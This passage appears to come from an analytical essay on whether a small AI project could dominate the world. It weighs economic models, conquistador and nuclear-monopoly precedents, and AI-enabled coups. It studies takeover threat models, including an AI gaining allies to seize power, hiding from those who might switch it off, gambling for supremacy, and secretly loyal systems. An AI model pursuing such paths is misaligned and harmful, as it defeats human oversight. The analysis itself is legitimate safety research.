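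The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain despite copying. If only a twentieth remained, the same calculation would give about 0.1. The calculation also gives the speed at which the gap grows, whereas λx is that speed per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For β and ρ, Sytsma used the full range from 0 to 1 because he had no historical evidence to narrow it.

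Another of Sytsma's assumptions that favours large gaps is that catching up doesn't get easier as the follower falls further behind. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if he accounted for this, gaps that now grow without limit would level off, though possibly at a very high level. He also leaves out trade in goods and the formation of alliances, which matter most in Davidson's argument about countries.

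We can learn little about a small team from these results, because the 100-fold gap is in income per person. If the blocs have equal populations, the leader produces 99% of their combined output. But if a team of 2,000 people became 100 times as productive per person as the world's 3 billion workers, it would produce only about a 15,000th as much as those workers do. The model would apply to a team only if it grew to roughly the size of a bloc or gained control of one.

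Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it started acting when the leader was already five times as rich. He simulated two packages of policies, each at three strengths. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often the strongest version of each prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

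| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Where denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial prevented the gap in only about a quarter of these cases. Sytsma concludes that a follower should not wait for proof that a decisive advantage is forming. Denial also requires the follower to have some control over what the leader buys, as the United States and its allies have over advanced chips.

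The results against self-reinforcing technology are poor partly because the policy Sytsma simulated is weak. The strongest version of denial lowers λx by 0.06, enough to make λx negative in only 12% of the cases where he had drawn a positive value. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would do better in the model, but Sytsma had no data on how far export controls or any other measure can lower λx.

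## Whether a project must out-produce the world to dominate it

The calculations so far treat output as the measure of power. Commenting on Grace's post, diegocaleiro argued that this makes the required gain too large, because a project might need to beat only part of the world, might take wealth instead of making it, or might only need to hold its rivals back.

### Beating, robbing or blocking the rest of the world

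One smaller target, suggested by diegocaleiro, is the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere. A billion-dollar team would still need a productivity gain of well over 1,000-fold to match the world's military spending, but a company with Anthropic's budget would need only an 87-fold gain.

The argument about theft is that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows would eventually own most of it. If the world's physical capital is worth $512 trillion and grows by 3% a year, a thief would have to steal about $15 trillion in the first year to take all the growth, roughly 450 times Anthropic's budget. Everyone else's capital would then stay constant, so the thief would own half of the total once it had doubled, after 23 years. Nobody could hide theft on that scale, so the thief would need the power to get away with it from the start.

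Christiano similarly argued that theft works only if the project is better at it than the rest of the world, and he expected AI to be more useful for production than for war. This was partly why he thought a dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets by force than to take other people's. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the completely unprepared world of 2014, but he would have been quite surprised if the world was still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

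In response, diegocaleiro suggested that a project could combine theft with other methods, as the Italian mafia does when it runs legal businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts the rest. A project that could stop its opponents from coordinating would never have to face all of them at once, so their combined resources would overstate the opposition it faced.

However, opponents might notice such a project early. The commenter TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds an AI that is superhuman at trading and hacking. Competitors would see the results immediately, and investigators would get involved before the AI had learned how to influence politicians or stop people from switching it off.

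The commenter diegocaleiro argued that a singleton could limit itself to preventing dangerous kinds of competition. Christiano didn't think such a limited singleton would be very important, and wasn't sure what it would mean. Another commenter, Sebastian_Hagen, described a more definite version, in which the leading AI watches other AIs and interferes only if they become too powerful. IAPS suggests that a country with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development.

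Blocking a rival can take far fewer resources than out-producing it. The commenter Liso cited Operation Opera, the Israeli air strike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, as an example of how others could stop a small group from gaining an advantage. A project's data centres are also vulnerable to attack, so this helps a small project only if it can strike first or stay hidden.

### A sudden change in what resources are worth

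Christiano himself described an exception to the output requirement. If AI research capacity suddenly became much more valuable, a company could go from having 0.01% of the world's resources to having 90%. He considered this the most realistic path of the kind diegocaleiro had in mind, but the rise in value would have to be unexpected as well as fast.

We can estimate how unexpected it would have to be. Suppose a resource has a probability p of becoming worth 90% of the world's wealth and will otherwise be worthless. Ignoring interest and risk, investors should be willing to pay 0.9p of the world's wealth for it today. If it sells for 0.01% of the world's wealth, they must believe p is about 1 in 9,000. If they thought p was 1%, the resource would already cost 90 times as much, and a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth could buy only about a ninetieth of it.

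Investors have already put $141 billion into Anthropic, so a revaluation of AI research would surprise fewer people now than in 2014. A company that gained from the revaluation would also have to keep its wealth. Governments could tax or seize a fortune of that size, as Christiano expected them to do with a dominant firm. The company could resist only if its research capacity also gave it power, which might happen if that capacity quickly led to better weapons or ways of persuading people.

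### Small armies that conquered empires

The commenter JoshuaFox gave the Spanish conquests in America as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, because forces of a few hundred men conquered two large empires. Kokotajlo developed this into an argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argued against the view, which he had heard from Grace, Christiano and others, that a conqueror must first become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

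| Commander | Target | European soldiers | Local support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernán Cortés | Aztec Empire, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro | Inca Empire, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some of the Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Local allies, who were crucial to his success |

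Cortés landed with one soldier for every 10,000 people in the Aztec Empire, if its population was five million. Christiano's figure is also 10,000, but Cortés's soldiers were not 10,000 times as effective as their opponents. They had steel, horses and cannon, but their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo said that from a list of their assets, he would have guessed that the conquistadors could defeat a force about ten times their size.

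Cortés made up the difference with allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, his army was about 99% local and roughly as large as the one defending the city. His force had grown between 160-fold and 400-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror can start small and defeat his rivals one at a time, gaining allies for the next battle with each victory. An AI might do the same by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge of the winners.

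Historians give more weight to disease than Kokotajlo does. A smallpox epidemic swept through Mexico during the war, and a plague and a civil war had already weakened the Inca Empire when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled the city, and that it killed his allies too. He also argued that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90%, the Spanish would still have beaten opponents 1,000 times their size. His critic Matthew Barnett thought that a society that had lost 90% of its people would hardly function, so its strength would fall by much more than 90%.

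The local allies also had their own aims. In the comments on Kokotajlo's talk, one reader cited the historian Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that the region contained many hostile peoples who sought allies against each other. The Spanish at first left most native rulers in place and took over the existing tribute system. They took a very long time to establish direct control, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. They had largely replaced the people at the top of an existing empire, which takes far fewer soldiers than conquering every town.

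The evidence is biased because much of it comes from the winners. According to Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. These writers had reasons to exaggerate what a few hundred Spaniards had achieved.

Afonso's campaign is probably a better comparison for AI, because disease did not help him and his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder in several battles. But he aimed only to control trade by taking strategic ports, so his success supports the idea that a small force can win by choosing a limited goal. He also failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

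The conquistadors were few, but they relied on ships, weapons and tactics that many European countries had developed over centuries, and the people they attacked had never encountered these before. An AI project would have to develop its advantage inside the world it wanted to conquer, and its rivals might be only a few months behind. Japan did much better than the Aztecs when American warships arrived in 1853. Its leaders knew what had happened to other countries, and they quickly modernised the army and the economy.

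None of these conquests came close to covering the world. A commenter on the talk observed that large premodern empires seem to have reached a limit of around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Kokotajlo agreed that empires become harder to hold together as they grow, because communication takes longer and their members have less in common. AI might remove some of those limits, but we can't tell from the historical cases whether it would.

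The British East India Company is a closer example than the conquistadors of a firm conquering a country. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Robert Clive persuaded the ruler's commander to change sides. The company went on to rule much of India, although its own output was tiny compared with India's. In 1858, after a major rebellion, the British government took over its territories. The company's rise fits Kokotajlo's view of conquest, and the government's takeover fits Christiano's view of expropriation, although it came about a century after Plassey.

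### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years. JoshuaFox, who had offered the Manhattan Project as a counterexample to Christiano, imagined the project attacking Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. This would have been very difficult even for the whole United States.

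The main problem was a shortage of bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter in a book on how states without nuclear weapons confront nuclear powers, gives these figures for the American arsenal:

| Year | Warheads | Total yield in megatons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Just over a month after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American air force asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The United States did not have 123 until 1949, the year its nuclear monopoly ended.

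Delivering the bombs was difficult too. Until mid-1948 the United States had only about 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry them, and in a simulated attack ordered later that year, no crew hit its target. The Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions, which American officials thought could overrun continental Europe in about six months. The Americans planned to retreat and bomb Soviet industry and armed forces over a long period while raising a ground force large enough to retake Europe or threaten Russia. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* concludes that the bombing alone would not have defeated the Soviet Union.

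Another commenter, Lumifer, had reached a similar conclusion from the Soviet experience in the Second World War. In 1941 and 1942 the Soviet Union lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, but it recovered. Lumifer expected that losing a few more cities would only have prompted Stalin to take the rest of Europe. So even with a unique weapon, the United States would have had to win largely by producing more, and by 1949 its economy was less than three times the size of the Soviet one.

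American leaders had other reasons not to attack. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 but conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking first. President Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped at first for international control of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed such a system in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

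American leaders may also have thought they had plenty of time. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, predictions of how soon other countries would get the bomb were crucial to American policy. In July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Whoever leads in AI could likewise overestimate their lead and wait too long to use it.

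Truman expected the nuclear monopoly to give the United States a great geopolitical advantage, but American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* says that he did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. Stalin avoided direct confrontation for several years. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands on Turkey and accepted having no occupation zone in Japan. But he blockaded Berlin in 1948 and continued to build his own bomb. The monopoly made Stalin more cautious but did not give the United States control over him.

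An AI might not show the same restraint. The commenter Larks thought the United States would probably have turned down a gamble with an even chance of world supremacy or destruction, but that an AI that didn't mind risk might have taken it. So we can infer little about AI from American reluctance. The shortage of bombs is more informative, because it would have limited any leader, whatever its motives. A similar shortage would limit an AI less if its weapons were software than if they were drones or missiles, which have to be manufactured.

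### Losing control before output accelerates

Kokotajlo argued in December 2020 that people could lose control of the future before AI had much effect on world output. A new technology has to spread widely before it makes the world economy grow faster, and this can take years. To gain power, an AI needs only to neutralise its opponents, which might take much less time.

Kokotajlo gave European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth rose sharply only around 1850. He thinks that by then it had long been too late for the rest of the world to prevent European domination.

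Christiano was not convinced, because he expected developers to turn AI into products much faster than earlier technologies, so that each generation could speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo accepted that this was possible and said his own argument was not conclusive. The colonial example also covers two centuries, during which large states did most of the conquering. So although it is good evidence that power can shift before growth accelerates, it is weak evidence that a small group could cause such a shift quickly.

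### Military superiority from a short lead

Aschenbrenner makes much larger claims about military power. He argues in Situational Awareness (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two to three years would be about as large an advantage as that. He thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid.

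The Gulf War is a poor test of whether technology can replace output, because the coalition had far more of both. The American economy alone was dozens of times the size of Iraq's. The coalition had months to assemble its forces without interference, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. It also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, so it did not have to govern Iraq afterwards.

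Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, consider nuclear weapons the central issue. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they argued that no country could use AI to dominate the world completely while its adversaries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, through better ways of finding hidden weapons and stopping missiles. That would be very difficult. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To have a 90% chance, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. However, the chances may not be independent, since a single weakness might expose all the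 weapons at once, and a superintelligent system might be good at finding one.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that AI could help the side hiding its weapons as much as the side looking for them, for example by producing convincing decoys. A lead might be brief, and the two sides might not know who had it, which could discourage an attack because the attacker has to be confident before it starts. But Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. The disagreement is partly about the size of the lead, because decoys that fool today's systems might not fool much better ones.

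Lawfare points out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, which gave him a financial interest in it but doesn't make him wrong. His argument also concerns countries, which already have armies, factories and territory. An AI company with the same lead would have to build or buy its weapons while being watched by a government that could shut it down.

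### The people who control the project

A project can employ thousands of people while only a few of them decide what it does. Bostrom therefore distinguished between the number of people working on a project and the number controlling it. Grace added that the people who run the project may be different from those who control the AI it produces.

Christiano's figure of 10,000 applies to a small group with a small budget. If ten people control a company with Anthropic's budget, the company would have to become 3,800 times as productive to match the rest of the world. If they control the American government and can direct the whole economy, the economy would have to become 2.9 times as productive. They need no gain in productivity to rule their own country, as many dictators have shown.

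Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and these people can refuse orders or change sides. This is one reason a few people inside the Manhattan Project could not have used the bomb to take power. Davidson and two colleagues argue in a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

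Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which this could concentrate power. The head of a government or company might openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trust. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's, giving them an advantage in planning, persuasion and weapons development. Bostrom had also recognised that AI could solve a project's problems with its members' loyalty.

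Any argument that treats a small group as having only its own resources has a serious gap, because the group might take over a large project from the inside. Christiano's explanation of why a small project would struggle to overtake a large one does not apply to such a group. The group would still have to get past the project's other members, its owners and the government, any of whom might discover the plan while the AI still depended on people. Even if it seized the United States, it would control only about a quarter of world output, other countries would have nuclear weapons, and former allies might stop cooperating.
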